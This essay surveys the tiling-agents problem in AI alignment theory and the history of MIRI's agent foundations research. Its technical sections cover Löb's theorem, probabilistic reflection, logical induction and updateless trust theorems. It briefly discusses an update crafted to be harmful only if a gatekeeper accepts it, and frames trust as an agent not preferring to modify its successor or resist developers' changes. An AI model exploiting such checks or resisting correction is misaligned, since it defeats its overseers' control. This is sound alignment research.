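Suppose an agent takes an action only if PA proves that the action is safe. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule. The agent reasons as follows.

1. The successor's code shows that it takes an action b only if PA proves that b is safe.
2. So if the successor takes b, then □(b is safe).
3. To approve the successor, the agent must prove that any action the successor takes is safe.
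4. To get from line 2 to line 3, it needs □(b is safe) → (b is safe) for every action b that it cannot rule out.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves this implication only for actions that it already proves safe.

The Löbian obstacle arises because PA never proves that a sentence is unprovable. The agent therefore can't rule out a harmful action by reasoning that PA will never prove it safe. It would have to check the successor's possible actions one by one, which the Vingean principle forbids.

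Adding the missing implications as axioms only moves the problem to a stronger theory. PA with the axiom □φ → φ for every φ is sound, and an agent that uses it can approve successors that use PA. But the agent still can't approve a successor that uses the agent's own, stronger theory, because a theory that contained these implications for its own proofs would prove every sentence.

Yudkowsky described the opposite failure, the procrastination paradox, in a 2013 technical note. An agent has to press a button at some point, but it doesn't matter when. Each day it presses the button unless it can prove that it will press it on a later day. Suppose a new theory avoids the Löbian obstacle, so the agent can rely on whatever it will prove in the future. Today it can reason as follows.

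1. Tomorrow the agent will either press the button or leave it alone.
2. If it leaves the button alone, it will have proved that it presses the button on some later day.
3. Whatever it proves tomorrow is true.
4. So in either case it will press the button after today, and it need not do so now.

The agent can reason the same way every day, so it never presses the button, and its theory has proved a falsehood. The theory may still be consistent. It proves that the agent presses the button on some day, and it also proves, for each particular day, that the agent doesn't press it that day. Logicians call such a theory ω-inconsistent. A good repair has to let the agent trust its successors without letting it put off its task forever.

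### Repairs that keep proofs

The simplest repair uses a descending series of theories. Let T₀ be PA, and let each Tₖ₊₁ be Tₖ plus the axiom "if Tₖ proves φ, then φ" for every φ. All of these theories are sound, and an agent that uses T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉₉. But each successor reasons with a weaker theory than its builder, whereas an agent that hopes to improve itself needs successors with stronger theories. The line also ends after 100 successors.

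Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism lets every generation use the same theory. The theory has an extra symbol K for an unspecified number, and an extra axiom that if K is greater than 0, whatever this theory proves about K is true of K − 1. The axiom is sound. It is trivially true when K is 0, so everything the theory proves is true of 0, which makes the axiom true when K is 1, and so on. The agent accepts an action if it can prove that the action is safe for the next K steps. If its successor has such a proof, the axiom guarantees safety for K − 1 steps after the successor takes over, and the present step brings the total to K. This goal is weaker than permanent safety, because K always stands for some finite number and the agent never proves that its successors will remain safe for ever.

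Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, changed what the agent has to prove about a successor. The setting comes from Slepnev. A program is asked either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program, whose code it can read, as its successor. The programmer wants the program to be good, meaning that every chain of accepted successors starting with it keeps accepting the chocolate.

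Suppose program A accepts the chocolate, and accepts a successor Y if and only if PA proves that Y is good. Program A is good, but PA can't prove it. To do so, PA would have to prove □(Y is good) → (Y is good) for every Y, including a program that refuses the chocolate. PA refutes "Y is good" for that program, so proving the implication would let PA prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

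Payor therefore replaced "good" with a weaker property, good*. A program is good* if it accepts the chocolate and PA proves that each successor it accepts is good*. Program B accepts the chocolate, and accepts Y if and only if PA proves that Y is good*. B trivially meets the definition of good*, because it accepts only successors that PA proves are good*. PA can prove that B is good*, so B accepts a copy of itself. B also accepts program A and every successor that A would accept.

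The definition of good* refers to itself only inside a box, so all properties that satisfy it are provably equivalent, and agents that use different versions will trust one another.

B's proof establishes less than the programmer wanted. It shows that B's successor will come with a proof of being good*, but not that the successor will accept the chocolate. To conclude that the tenth successor accepts it, one must assume ten times over that what PA proves is true. A person who believes PA is sound can do this, but B can't. Payor acknowledges this, calls the method brittle, and notes that the idea dates back at least 13 years. B even rejects a program that accepts Y when PA proves that PA proves that Y is good*. Accepting that program would require PA to prove □□⊥ → □⊥ in the case where Y refuses the chocolate. This formula fails at world 1 in a column of worlds, where □□⊥ is true and □⊥ is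 false.

The weaker standard would also be dangerous for a task that an agent can postpone. Suppose we call a program good* if it either presses the button or hands over to a successor that PA proves good*. A program that always hands over to its own copy is good* if and only if PA proves that it is. The claim that it is good* is therefore a Henkin sentence, which PA proves. The program would pass the test without any copy ever pressing the button. The chocolate example avoids this problem only because each program in the chain must itself accept the chocolate.

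### Why probability seemed to help

The 2013 draft included only an extension to probabilistic environments, described in its abstract as "very crude", and left the general problem open. Part of the difficulty is that new evidence can lower a probability, whereas logical reasoning is monotonic, meaning that new premises never cancel a conclusion. That year, however, Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem fails for probabilistic belief.

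The probabilistic counterpart of Löb's theorem fails in a simple case. Let P(φ) be the probability that an agent gives to φ. The counterpart would be that if the agent is certain of "if P(φ) is at least ½, then φ", it is also certain of φ. Suppose the agent gives the contradiction ⊥ probability 0 and is certain that P(⊥) is below ½. Then it is certain of "if P(⊥) is at least ½, then ⊥", because it is certain that the first part is false. But it still gives ⊥ probability 0. PA can't be in this position, because it can't prove that ⊥ is unprovable.

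This example requires an agent that knows something about its own probabilities, but knowing all of them exactly leads to a contradiction. The contradiction comes from a sentence L that is equivalent to "P(L) is below ½". If P(L) is below ½, the agent is certain of that, and therefore of L, so P(L) must be 1. If P(L) is ½ or more, the agent is certain that L is false, so P(L) must be 0.

Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz avoided the contradiction in 2013 by making the agent's self-knowledge slightly imprecise. Their reflection principle states that for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b,

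if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1.

Suppose an agent assigns a probability P to every sentence and knows each of these probabilities to within any margin, but not always exactly. Let L be the sentence "P(L) is less than ½". Then P(L) is ½, and the agent is certain that P(L) lies between 0.499 and 0.501 without knowing whether it is below ½. "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic" proves that some assignment of probabilities satisfies this condition for all sentences at once, including sentences about P.

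The principle has a flaw, which appears with a sentence G equivalent to "P(G) is below 1". If P(G) were below 1, the agent would be certain of that, and therefore certain of G, which would make P(G) equal to 1. This is a contradiction, so P(G) is 1. But then the agent is certain of G, and so of the false claim that P(G) is below 1. By the reflection principle, it is also certain that P(G) is above 0.9, above 0.99, and so on. It therefore believes that P(G) falls short of 1 by some positive amount, while ruling out every amount one could name. Similarly, the procrastinating agent believes that it will press the button on some day, while ruling out every day one could name. Fallenstein showed in 2014 that the procrastination paradox reappears in this framework.

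The framework is also impossible to compute. Later MIRI work on reflective oracles, imaginary devices that help an agent reason about other agents like itself, has a related limitation. *Seeking Collaborators* (Demski, 2024) compares both approaches to prophecy, since they let a computation look ahead to the output of any computation, including its own. An agent with this power could trust its successor by foreseeing everything the successor will do, so these approaches do not meet the Vingean principle.

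### Logical induction and its kind of self-trust

*Logical Induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI published in 2016, replaced the earlier approach with one that a computer could in principle run. It addresses logical uncertainty, which is a reasoner's uncertainty about facts that follow from what it knows but that it has not yet worked out. A logical inductor sets prices for sentences of arithmetic, as though each were a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. The price on day n is the inductor's probability for the sentence on that day. As the days pass, a slow process proves more and more theorems.

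A logical inductor must set its prices so that, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains, no polynomial-time trader can earn unlimited profit while risking only a limited amount. A polynomial-time trader is a trading program whose running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. If PA proved every sentence in some easily generated list but the inductor kept pricing them below 0.9, such a trader could buy each one and make unlimited profit. The prices must therefore approach 1, and they can do so long before the proofs appear. If no fast program can predict the distant digits of π, the inductor eventually gives each possible digit a probability of about one tenth.

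The trading condition requires only that the inductor not be easy to exploit. This is weaker than the usual standard of rational belief, which forbids any set of bets guaranteed to lose money. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) explains that the usual standard assumes a bookmaker who knows exactly as much as the agent. That assumption is hard to apply when both could learn more just by thinking longer.

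The condition implies several forms of self-trust:

- For any computable limit, however fast it grows with n, the inductor becomes nearly certain that PA has no proof of a contradiction within the limit for day n.
- Today's price for a sentence is close to the price that the inductor expects on a given later day.
- If the inductor supposes that its later price for a sentence will be above p, its present probability for the sentence on that supposition is roughly p or more.

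Self-referential sentences don't cause problems here. The price of the sentence "today's price for this sentence is below ½" approaches ½ over time, because traders could exploit any price that stayed clearly above or below ½.

The inductor's probability that PA is consistent, with no limit on proof length, converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. More seriously for tiling, the other results are only approximate, and their errors vanish in the limit with no guarantee of when. A trader's profit must stay bounded but need not be zero, so the inductor can still make a serious mistake on any particular day. Payor raises this when discussing a suggestion to use probabilities in the chocolate problem. The guarantee that such distortions are finite over an infinite run gives little reason to trust the probabilities on the safety question one cares about.

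An agent can also trust its future beliefs without trusting its future actions. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* tried to get from the first kind of trust to the second by using the fact that an agent that picks the best option does at least as well as it would with any other. The argument fails if the agent explores, that is, if it sometimes tries other actions to see what happens. But without exploration, the agent may have no well-defined beliefs about what those actions would lead to. According to *Seeking Collaborators*, Sam Eisenstat obtained a limited tiling result for agents based on logical induction, and Demski hoped to improve that result significantly.

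### Trust as having no wish to interfere

Demski and colleagues approached the problem from decision theory. They define trust as a relation between two agents at particular moments. The first trusts the second if it does not prefer to modify the second when given the opportunity. Trust is relative to a set of possible modifications. A set of properties tiles if an agent at earlier moments trusts itself at later ones with respect to modifications that could remove those properties. The definition doesn't mention proof, and it covers more than self-modification, since the first agent could be a human deciding whether to rely on an AI system, or an AI system whose developers want to change or shut it down.

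Their agents follow updateless decision theory, because an agent that updates on what it sees may not tile. In one example, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average. An agent that updates on seeing heads will refuse, because paying now only loses it $10. Before the toss, it would have wanted to rewrite itself to pay, so its design doesn't tile. An updateless agent still evaluates its choice with its original probabilities, so it pays.

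The theory has two versions. UDT 1.1 chooses its whole policy, meaning its response to every possible observation, in a single calculation, while UDT 1.0 chooses each response separately. If an agent earns $10 for pressing a green button twice, $5 for pressing a red one twice and nothing otherwise, UDT 1.1 presses green both times, but UDT 1.0 may press red both times if it expects its other self to press red.

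The first theorem concerns UDT 1.1 and needs one assumption, Policy Fairness, which is that a policy's value depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. For any policy that includes self-modification, there is another that behaves identically without it. For example, a robot could pretend to rewire its circuits and then act as though it had. The two policies therefore have the same value, so UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent decides everything in one calculation and never has to trust a later decision that it can't foresee.

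The second theorem, for UDT 1.0, adds an assumption called Policy Coordination, which rules out cases like the red and green buttons. Under this assumption, if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of its actions must also look at least as good to the agent. Suppose that UDT 1.0 strictly preferred some self-modifying action. A policy that only imitates the modification is worth as much as the agent's own policy, which makes it. By Policy Coordination, the imitation must then look at least as good as the modification, which contradicts the strict preference. This proves the theorem, but Policy Coordination comes close to assuming the conclusion. In the paper's words, the agent relies on "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good".

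The third theorem comes closer to the original aim. Suppose that an agent makes one choice on Monday and another on Tuesday, and that on Monday it could rewire itself so that it will turn left on Tuesday. The theorem uses five assumptions:

- *Limited Self-Modification.* Each modification changes the response to exactly one other observation and can't force a further modification.
- *Fine-Grained Fairness.* Rewiring is worth the same as pretending to rewire and turning left on Tuesday anyway.
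- *Faith in Joint Argmax.* Some pair of Monday and Tuesday actions is best. The agent may not know which Tuesday action its own calculation will pick out as part of the best pair, but it expects to do at least as well with that action as the best pair would do.
- *Action Coordination.* The agent is certain that the Tuesday action that looks best on its own is also the one that belongs to the best pair.
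- *Knowledge of Decision Procedure.* The agent is certain that it chooses by the rule of UDT 1.0, although it needn't know which action the rule will select.

The proof compares rewiring with the best ordinary action on Monday.

1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, rewiring is worth the same as pretending to rewire and then turning left.
2. These two actions are one possible pair, so they are worth no more than the best pair.
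3. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the best pair is worth no more than the agent expects from its best Monday action if it takes on Tuesday whatever it calculates to be part of the best pair.
4. By Action Coordination, that Tuesday action is the one that UDT 1.0 would select.
5. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent already expects to follow UDT 1.0 on Tuesday, so line 3 describes simply what it expects from its best ordinary action on Monday.

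Rewiring is therefore never strictly better. The agent trusts its later self because of how that self decides, without knowing what it will do.

Löb's theorem doesn't block any step of this proof. But the step from "my successor will judge this action best" to "this action will be as good as the best" plays the same role as the step from □(b is safe) to "b is safe". A proof-based agent can't take that step in general. The probabilistic agent can take the corresponding step, but so far only because Demski and colleagues assume it.

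They call their results "mathematical sketches" and list the weaknesses. The limits on self-modification are severe. The assumptions also require the agent to have probabilities about its own probabilities, and handling these rigorously would need a framework such as that of Christiano and co-authors. The most doubtful assumption is Faith in Joint Argmax, which requires the agent to know how good its future choice will be or to overestimate it. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and concede that the assumption almost violates the Vingean principle.

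An ideal reasoner who knew every consequence of its beliefs could satisfy the assumption, but a realistic theorem needs an account of agents that are still working those consequences out. Logical induction is the obvious candidate, but it fits badly with updatelessness, because an updateless agent does what it would have committed to at the start, when a logical inductor's probabilities can be almost arbitrary. A related question, which Demski's *coherent care* (2026) treats as one of the main open ones for UDT, is what an agent's starting probabilities are in real life, including which mathematical truths they already reflect. *Understanding Trust* conjectures that an agent can escape its bad early opinions by acting on later reasoning wherever that does not affect its prospects in other possible situations. The paper doesn't prove this, partly because nobody has settled what counts as an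 observation when an agent learns only by thinking.

### Learning instead of omniscience

A later manuscript, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to do without the ideal reasoner. It has no date or byline and appears on the website of a researcher who signs as Ed. Ed is probably Eduard Kapelko, the sole author of *Cyclic Ablation* (2025), because the site lists a paper on cyclic ablation among Ed's projects.

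The manuscript allows Faith in Joint Argmax to fail by some amount ε. The proof above uses that assumption only once, so the agent prefers a self-modification by at most ε. The manuscript then shows how learning could reduce this error. The agent faces the same choices round after round and tests hypotheses that each specify an action and the reward to expect from it. Under the manuscript's conditions, the agent's preference for self-modification, averaged over all rounds, tends to zero.

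One condition is that the agent's action in one situation carries no information about its action in the other. If this condition fails, the manuscript offers two alternatives. The agent can accept tiling only within a limited set of situations, which may not include the best one. Or it can commit to exploring, so that it tries every pair of actions infinitely often while the share of exploratory rounds shrinks to zero. The earlier preliminary attempt failed because of exploration, but exploration does no harm here because the theorem concerns long-run averages, which a vanishing share of rounds doesn't affect. An agent that acts only once can't use this method.

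An average error that tends to zero is a much weaker guarantee than Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted from proofs. A commenter on Payor's post proposed a more suitable standard for probabilistic successors. If generation n fails with probability at most εₙ, then the product of all the terms 1 − εₙ, which is the chance that no generation ever fails, must stay close to 1. Errors of 1/n, starting from the second generation, average out to zero, but the product of the terms 1 − 1/n also goes to zero, so if these errors were risks of disaster, some generation would almost certainly fail. The manuscript measures errors in expected reward, not in risk of disaster, but its theorem doesn't exclude errors that shrink this slowly.

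Self-reference can also directly defeat a probabilistic check of successors. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) considers a gatekeeper, a program that accepts or rejects proposed updates to a system. An update can contain the gatekeeper's code and behave differently depending on the gatekeeper's decision, so that the update is an improvement if rejected and harmful if accepted. So no gatekeeper that always reaches a decision can accept every improvement and nothing else. The result also covers gatekeepers that decide partly at random with a bounded chance of error. Exhaustive checking works if there is a known, finite number of proposals and the gatekeeper judges each by a limited test. But a series of updates can then raise the test score while the system's true performance falls.

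### A restated problem with different prerequisites

The Löbian obstacle, the descending theories and the procrastination paradox require only basic knowledge of provability logic. So does the core of Payor's result, although a reader needs a working knowledge of GL to see quickly which successors program B will reject, or to judge a variant of good*. Löb's theorem motivated the probabilistic work, but the proofs there don't use it and require other mathematics. A reader who knows conditional expectations and is patient with notation can follow all three theorems of *Understanding Trust* without any modal logic. Logical induction requires computability and arguments about limits, and *Tiling Without Omniscience* also requires some learning theory.

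Researchers have restated the tiling problem more than they have abandoned it, though very few still work on it. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski knew of nobody else from the earlier efforts who was continuing. In the discussion below it, someone answering a question about the Löbian obstacle wrote, "I have lost interest in the Löbian approach to tiling", because probabilistic results seem strong enough and their solutions look less suspicious. The respondent still expects Löb-like reasoning to be useful for cooperation between agents, but hopes to replace Löb's theorem there with a simpler result, Payor's Lemma.

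Demski's current version of the question is when one logical inductor should trust another. In a project description at MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with AI safety researchers, the first inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress and the second represents the progress of AI. In *What comes with cheap math?*, Demski describes working on such models with Anson Berns in 2026 and asking Anthropic's AI model Claude to verify everything in Lean.

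## Why did agent foundations move away from proof-based agents?

MIRI's changing advice to newcomers reflects the move. In 2015, Soares divided the institute's research into six areas and told readers to learn some basic set theory, computability, logic and probability before choosing one. He listed provability logic under decision theory, because MIRI's toy models of interacting agents relied on it, and first-order logic, the logic of "all" and "some" in which PA is written, under the study of self-improving agents. For the other four areas, which included value learning, he listed no logic beyond the basics. So even when provability logic was most popular, MIRI did not expect every newcomer to learn it.

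A note from September 2016 mentions a second MIRI agenda, on machine learning, which the guide doesn't cover. In March 2019 MIRI changed its advice. It invited programmers to apply for engineering jobs that required no familiarity with its research, and sent people who wanted theory to Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* and to Garrabrant's exercises on fixed-point theorems. *Embedded Agency* still uses Löb's theorem, in the problem of the $5 and $10 bills, but doesn't require readers to calculate in GL. By June 2022 MIRI was hiring less. It recommended a general field guide, advice on independent research and its researchers' published conversations from late 2021, and referred questions about getting involved to Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

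MIRI did not explain in any of these notes why it had stopped recommending provability logic. Other documents suggest three causes, which people often treat as one. Researchers found a better model of reasoning than proof, a major funder doubted that this kind of theory would apply to real AI systems, and MIRI's leaders came to believe that too little time remained for it. These causes have different implications for someone deciding whether to learn the logic.

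### Proof as a stand-in

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, set out the programme behind the guide. They wanted to do for general intelligence what Claude Shannon did for chess in 1950, when he described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. No computer can complete that search, but without the idea of the tree it would be hard to say why any practical shortcut should work. The idea was not obvious beforehand. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. A proof-based agent with unlimited time to search for proofs is a similar idealisation.

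They also chose problems that researchers could make progress on immediately. This probably favoured logic, which already had exact definitions and many theorems.

But they did not expect real agents to reason mainly by proof. They expected almost all of a smarter-than-human agent's reasoning to involve logical uncertainty. Standard probability theory can't represent this uncertainty because it assumes that reasoners know every logical consequence of what they know. Nobody had a satisfactory alternative, so the 2015 guide recommended reasoning about proofs "in lieu of a working theory of logical uncertainty".

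They anticipated the objection that the Löbian obstacle might come from the formal models and disappear in realistic agents. They answered that many of the same difficulties had already reappeared in early probabilistic systems. In 2016, logical induction supplied much of the missing theory, which removed most of the reason for using proof as a substitute.

This counts against using provability logic to model how an agent thinks when a probabilistic model is available, but not against using it where proof itself is needed. Soares and Fallenstein noted that engineers already use formal methods for software that must be extremely reliable, such as autopilots, and that an AI system might do the same before a dangerous self-modification, even if it relied on probabilities for everything else. Logical induction doesn't remove the Löbian obstacle for a system that requires proof.

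Proof had a different purpose in decision theory too, where Soares and Fallenstein needed a way to define what would happen if a deterministic agent did something it doesn't in fact do. They were optimistic that games between programs that read each other's code would help. Work on those games produced FairBot and PrudentBot but no satisfactory criterion for the best modal agent, and spurious proofs showed that "if I do a, I get u" behaves badly as a formula of PA. These limitations of the proof-based approach would have been reasons to look for alternatives even without logical induction.

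### Doubts about relevance

The most detailed outside assessment came from Daniel Dewey, who led work on technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that had funded MIRI. In *My current thoughts on MIRI's “highly reliable agent design” work*, Dewey (2017) used the quoted phrase, the agenda's own name, for research that seeks a complete and principled description of how an AI system should reason and decide, including work on decision theory, logical uncertainty and the problem of trusting a successor.

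Dewey reconstructed MIRI's argument as follows.

1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and beyond some point people may be unable to correct it.
2. Without a satisfying description of how an AI system should reason and decide, its designers will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes in the design could be catastrophic.
4. So the safest course is to find such a description first.

Dewey and colleagues spent more than 100 hours trying to write a more detailed case for this research, but found none that seemed both persuasive and faithful to MIRI's views. Dewey agreed that existing theories were unsatisfying and that some design mistakes would be catastrophic, but doubted that the research would produce a description that applied to real systems. Nobody seemed to have used a complete set of axioms to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. The closest precedent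 was AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, but the strongest evidence Dewey found of its usefulness was that two machine learning researchers called it a useful source of inspiration. Even if researchers could describe a neural network as an approximation to some ideal reasoner, the description might not help them understand how the network fails. The work also had little support among AI researchers, including the experts who had reviewed MIRI's papers for Open Philanthropy in 2016.

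Dewey estimated that if this research matured while little other alignment work was done, it would have about a 20 per cent chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI. Taking other approaches into account lowered the estimate to about 10 per cent. The main alternative was to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, an idea Dewey took largely from Paul Christiano. Christiano had worked on the Löbian cooperation results and the probabilistic reflection principle before turning to machine learning.

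Dewey thought a 10 per cent chance was still enough reason to continue the research, especially as few other people would do it. Dewey also thought MIRI was about the right size for this purpose and considered its decision theory a very significant advance in philosophy.

Soares replied that AIXI had little influence partly because it combined ideas that the field already used. He considered the work of Shannon and Alan Turing, and the probability theory that researchers use to justify machine learning methods, better examples of useful basic theory. Understanding logical uncertainty was meant to help with many failures at once rather than prevent a particular one, because any system that reasons about the physical world has to deal with it. Soares also gave an example of a small early decision with lasting consequences. In the early 1970s, the designers of the programming language C chose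 to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and this still causes security flaws.

Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, suspected that Christiano's approach looked better only because fewer people had criticised it. Christiano replied that it was also concrete enough to criticise, and that MIRI's programme would run into many of the same problems. Logical inductors, for example, have reliability problems like those of machine learning systems. Christiano thought this was a reason to work on the shared problems instead of topics such as decision theory and self-reference.

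Another commenter, Kaj Sotala, compared MIRI's research with temporal logic, which engineers use to specify how programs that share data should behave. A typical requirement is that a process that requests a resource will eventually get it. Temporal logic doesn't describe the whole program and can't help with memory use or screen design, but it prevents errors that are otherwise easy to make. The comparison suits provability logic well, since both are modal logics and can be useful without describing a system completely. But engineers already had programs to which they could apply temporal logic, whereas in 2017 no AI system of practical importance chose its actions by searching for proofs about other agents.

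A principled theory would also be worth more if AI improved suddenly. As another commenter argued, gradual progress would let developers test their systems and learn from failures, while a sudden jump might require them to get the fundamentals right on the first attempt.

Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, still described the approach as one of the most controversial and ambitious in AI safety. Since then, AI development has mostly supported Dewey's doubts about applicability. Richard Ngo, a researcher who admires agent foundations, conceded this in the discussion of *What just happened* (Ngo, 2026). He wrote that AI had come much closer to human-level generality without anyone learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence.

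For a newcomer who wants to influence the AI systems that companies are building, this is the most serious of the three causes. Proof-based agents are an extreme case of what Dewey criticised, since most of them need unlimited proof search and perfect copies of each other's code. But Dewey's doubts also covered logical uncertainty, so they apply to logical induction too. Someone who finds them convincing has much more reason to leave agent foundations altogether than to stay and study probability instead of provability.

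### Too little time

MIRI's leaders turned most of their effort to engineering-heavy research in 2017, and had largely given up on it by the end of 2020. The Agent Foundations team continued after that, but MIRI announced in its June 2024 newsletter that the team, which included Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month. As AI advanced, Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would yield significant results "within the relevant timeframes". MIRI considered giving the team a different focus, or hosting it as an independent group with its own restricted funding, before deciding on a complete separation.

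By then MIRI was campaigning for a halt to developing smarter-than-human AI. In the discussion of the newsletter from MIRI (2024), one reader objected that a halt is useful only if somebody uses the extra time, so MIRI should keep supporting research on the remaining problems. Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered that the institute still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more, but that its leaders didn't have "enough aggregate hope in Agent Foundations in particular". Bensinger personally thought it good that the work existed. MIRI's leaders therefore considered the field's prospects as well as the time available, and they had less hope for it than for some other research.

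Neither consideration was specific to provability logic. If superintelligence is only a few years away, any theory that needs decades will come too late, whether it comes from modal logic, learning theory or the study of abstraction. The closure also can't have caused the move away from proofs, because MIRI had stopped directing newcomers to provability logic by 2019, and by 2024 Demski was looking for tiling results about probabilistic agents.

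The argument from time also conflicts with one of the arguments for theory, because sudden progress would make it more important to understand the fundamentals in advance, but rapid progress leaves less time to do so. Having AI systems do some of the research might ease this conflict. A reader of MIRI's newsletter drafted an open letter against the closure, arguing that researchers should be ready to use AI assistance when it became good enough. The reader later decided that the team would be better off in its own organisation.

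### Where the researchers went

That organisation was slow to appear. A network called AFFINE applied for money on behalf of several former team members but received relatively little. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) described having been out of work for a little over a month, without a grant, and asked readers for donations. People inside and outside MIRI had advised Demski to continue with much the same research, and tiling remained the main project, but Demski wanted to work more openly. MIRI had kept some of its research secret, and Demski thought this had deprived the research of useful feedback and slowed it significantly.

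In 2026 Demski, Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat, Jeremy Gillen and Kaarel Hänni joined a new Agent Foundations team at Resolution, a nonprofit started by researchers from Timaeus and the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of the grant is a base amount, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) quotes the funder's chief executive calling it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet".

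Coefficient Giving is the current name of Open Philanthropy, so the organisation for which Dewey wrote the 2017 assessment now funds the successor to MIRI's team. The grant doesn't mean that it has rejected Dewey's conclusions, since agent foundations is only part of the theoretical and experimental research the grant supports. The case for the grant also depends on Resolution's argument that AI systems can now make real progress in theory, and that theoretical research offers more ways than experiments do to check whether automated work is correct. Dewey had no reason to consider this in 2017. If Resolution is right, theoretical research may become faster, which would weaken the objection that it takes too long, equally for provability logic and its rivals.

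The new team hasn't returned to modal agents. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen lists projects on how minds form concepts, on trust and legitimacy, and on better foundations for game theory. The work on trust continues the tiling programme in its probabilistic form. Gillen's list of earlier research to build on includes tiling agents, updateless decision theory and logical induction, but not the Löbian cooperation results. Gillen recommends *Embedded Agency* above all for the motivation behind the research, as MIRI did in 2019.

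Gillen largely shares Soares and Yudkowsky's pessimism about timing. Agent foundations, like most AI safety work, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and Gillen considers delaying superintelligence a higher priority. The team joined Resolution partly to try using AI to speed up its research, though Gillen is unsure how much this will help.

### Later verdicts on the work

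MIRI praised the departing team in its newsletter for "some stellar work" and a true attempt at one of humanity's most important problems. Ngo argues in a retrospective that most alignment research has become engineering, and that agent foundations is the only part of the field that consistently aims at new scientific concepts. Ngo counts the Löbian cooperation result among the community's "very deep insights", but admits that nobody has yet built on it in a way that makes its depth obvious. Ngo also reports that a logic professor considers the 2013 paper on the probabilistic reflection principle groundbreaking and thinks it belongs in every logic textbook.

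Some readers disagreed. One expected intelligence to be too complicated for theories like those of physics, so that any simple theory of it would need wildly unrealistic assumptions. Ngo replied that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or life before Darwin. The comparison is a reason to keep trying, but it doesn't show that this particular theory will succeed.

A commenter whom the Löbian cooperation paper credits with its main result, evidently Slepnev, had more modest hopes for agent foundations than Ngo. They saw little connection between the field and the AI systems now being developed, and called it "only" an extremely enjoyable area of mathematics and philosophy. The lack of follow-up that Ngo concedes fits this view better than his own. But so few people have worked on the subject that twelve years without a major application is weak evidence against it.

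## What mathematics do current research programmes ask of a newcomer?

People who enter agent foundations now usually start from one of a few research programmes, each with its own mathematical language. In nearly all of them, newcomers are expected to prove theorems, but this doesn't require studying provability. One can prove theorems about agents for years without writing a formula about PA's own proofs.

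### Regret and sets of probabilities

Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda has the longest list of prerequisites. In a 2023 interview with Petillo, Kosoy contrasted it with the "proof-theoretic models" that MIRI had used. She starts from AIXI and reinforcement learning theory and looks for what they lack. Reinforcement learning theory is the study of agents that learn from rewards how to act in an unknown environment.

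The agenda's central quantity is regret, the reward an agent loses because it has to learn about its environment. Suppose one slot machine pays $1 on 60 per cent of plays and another pays $1 on 50 per cent. Someone who knows this expects $600 from 1,000 plays. A learner who spends 200 of those plays on the worse machine expects $580, a regret of $20. A regret bound guarantees that regret stays below some limit in every environment of a given kind. If the limit grows as fast as √T, where T is the number of plays, the average loss per play approaches zero as T grows.

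Most regret bounds assume that one of the agent's hypotheses describes the environment exactly. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) object that the physical world is far too complex for this, so they allow a hypothesis to describe only part of the environment. A household robot, for instance, might have good probabilities for how furniture moves but only a range of possibilities for how people behave.

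They represent such a belief by a closed convex set of probability distributions. "Convex" means that the set contains every mixture of its members. Researchers also call this a credal set, the term that Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) uses. If Ψ is the set and f is a reward, the expected reward is the worst case:

E_Ψ[f] = the minimum of E_μ[f] over all distributions μ in Ψ.

A hypothesis assigns a set of this kind to each action. Whenever the agent acts, the environment may pick any distribution from that action's set, and its choice may change each time, even in response to what the agent did earlier. Regret is how far the agent's reward falls short of the best reward that the hypothesis guarantees.

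Suppose that, under one hypothesis, machine A pays $1 half the time and machine B's chance of paying $1 is always between 30 and 90 per cent. A guarantees 50 cents a play and B only 30, so the standard for 1,000 plays is $500. If a second hypothesis is also true, that B's chance never falls below 70 per cent, the standard rises to $700. An agent with low regret against both hypotheses must therefore earn nearly $700 or more, so planning for the worst case doesn't stop it from exploiting a favourable environment once it has learned enough.

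Much of the research on hostile environments judges a learner against the best single action in hindsight, which is a stricter standard. Appel and Kosoy reject it because in some environments of this type, regret by that standard must grow exponentially with the length of an episode. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) also notes that the worst-case standard is easier to meet. But its learner has to discover the set of distributions, which the learner in the related field of smoothed online learning knows from the start.

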